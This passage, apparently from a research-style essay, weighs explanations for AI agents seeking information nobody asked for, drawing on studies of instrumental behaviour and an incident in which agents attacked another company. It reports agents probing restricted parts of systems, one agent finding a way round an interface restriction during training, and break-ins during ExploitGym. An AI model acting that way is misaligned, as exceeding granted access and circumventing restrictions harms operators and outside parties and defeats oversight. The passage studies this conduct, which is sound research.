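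The agents also gave nothing up by inquiring, because they had no other goal to delay and the software restarted them whether or not they had anything left to ask. Their only source of new facts was the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, while o3 sent 0.7, although o3 had set out to build "a rich knowledge base". The agents mostly reworked what they already knew. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design.

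### Tests of instrumental goals

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested directly whether models pursue the aims that instrumental convergence predicts. They gave ten models realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which breaking an instruction would be useful for certain goals, and used programs to check what the agents did in 1,680 samples. Most of the models showed instrumental behaviour at least occasionally, but it was rare. Two of the ten models, both Gemini, accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three of the tasks accounted for 84.9%.

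This is what we would expect if the behaviour depends on the model and the situation, and it is evidence against a strong disposition shared by all capable models. But it is only indirect evidence about seeking knowledge, because these totals combine different kinds of instrumental behaviour, including self-preservation.

The same difficulty arises with InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks in six groups based on the classic list of convergent aims. According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), another model scores each response from 0 to 1, and a threshold of 0.5 turns these scores into a single "instrumental rate". Because this rate covers all six groups, it does not measure how much information a model seeks.

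Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues vary one condition at a time, including how useful the forbidden act is, whether the agent has permission, and whether an honest route is available. This design would work well for testing information-gathering. If the forbidden act were looking something up, researchers could see whether agents stopped doing it when the answer became useless.

### Competing explanations

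Agents may gather information that nobody requested because they reason that it will raise their score. They may also do it out of habit, because similar behaviour earned rewards in training, or because they are imitating the scientists, hackers and fictional robots in the text they learned from. Or they may have a general disposition to acquire knowledge. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions about when the behaviour should stop.

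| Explanation | If the agent learns exactly how to pass | If training never rewards probing | If the prompt stops mentioning exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning towards a score | It stops | It still probes where this would clearly help | Little change |
| Habit from training | It may carry on in familiar ways | It rarely probes | Little change |
| Imitation of text | It carries on if the story calls for it | Little change | Large change |
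| General disposition | It carries on and turns to other subjects | Depends on where the disposition came from | Little change |

The evidence for habit comes mainly from OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. As the run went on, agents more often probed parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a post, but its interface did not allow this. The agent searched its surroundings until it found a way round the restriction, and the training rewarded it.

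A growing ability to reason about how to score well would produce the same rise, because training rewarded the probing. Separating the two explanations would require comparing this model with one whose training never rewarded such probing. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of AI misbehaviour to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it, which is a step towards such a comparison.

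OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that its customers get. Such a large drop suggests that the tendency isn't a fixed trait. But the figure covers only break-ins, and an agent told not to break in might obey and still want the information.

Imitation may explain the tone of the agents' reasoning, such as the "OH MY GOD!" when one of them found the message board. It is a weaker explanation for why probing increased during training. It better explains the behavior of Szeider's agents, which had no score to pursue and a prompt that described them as explorers.

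Habit and reasoning together seem the most likely explanation for the incident. Training had taught the agents to probe when they were stuck, and their beliefs about the scorer determined what they probed for. The case for a general disposition to seek knowledge is much weaker. It rests on a few remarks and on exploration that nearly always accompanied an interest in the scorer. All the agents in the incident also had the same kind of goal, so their behaviour can't show that they would give up resources for knowledge across many different goals. Still, a search for one narrow kind of fact was enough to cause a serious attack on another company.

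The most direct experiment would repeat the impossible tasks, truthfully tell some agents that the flag alone is enough to pass, and let them keep running after they submit the flag. Agents that had been investigating only to get a score would then have no reason to continue. Researchers can't currently do this with the model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. They would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up the other 5%.
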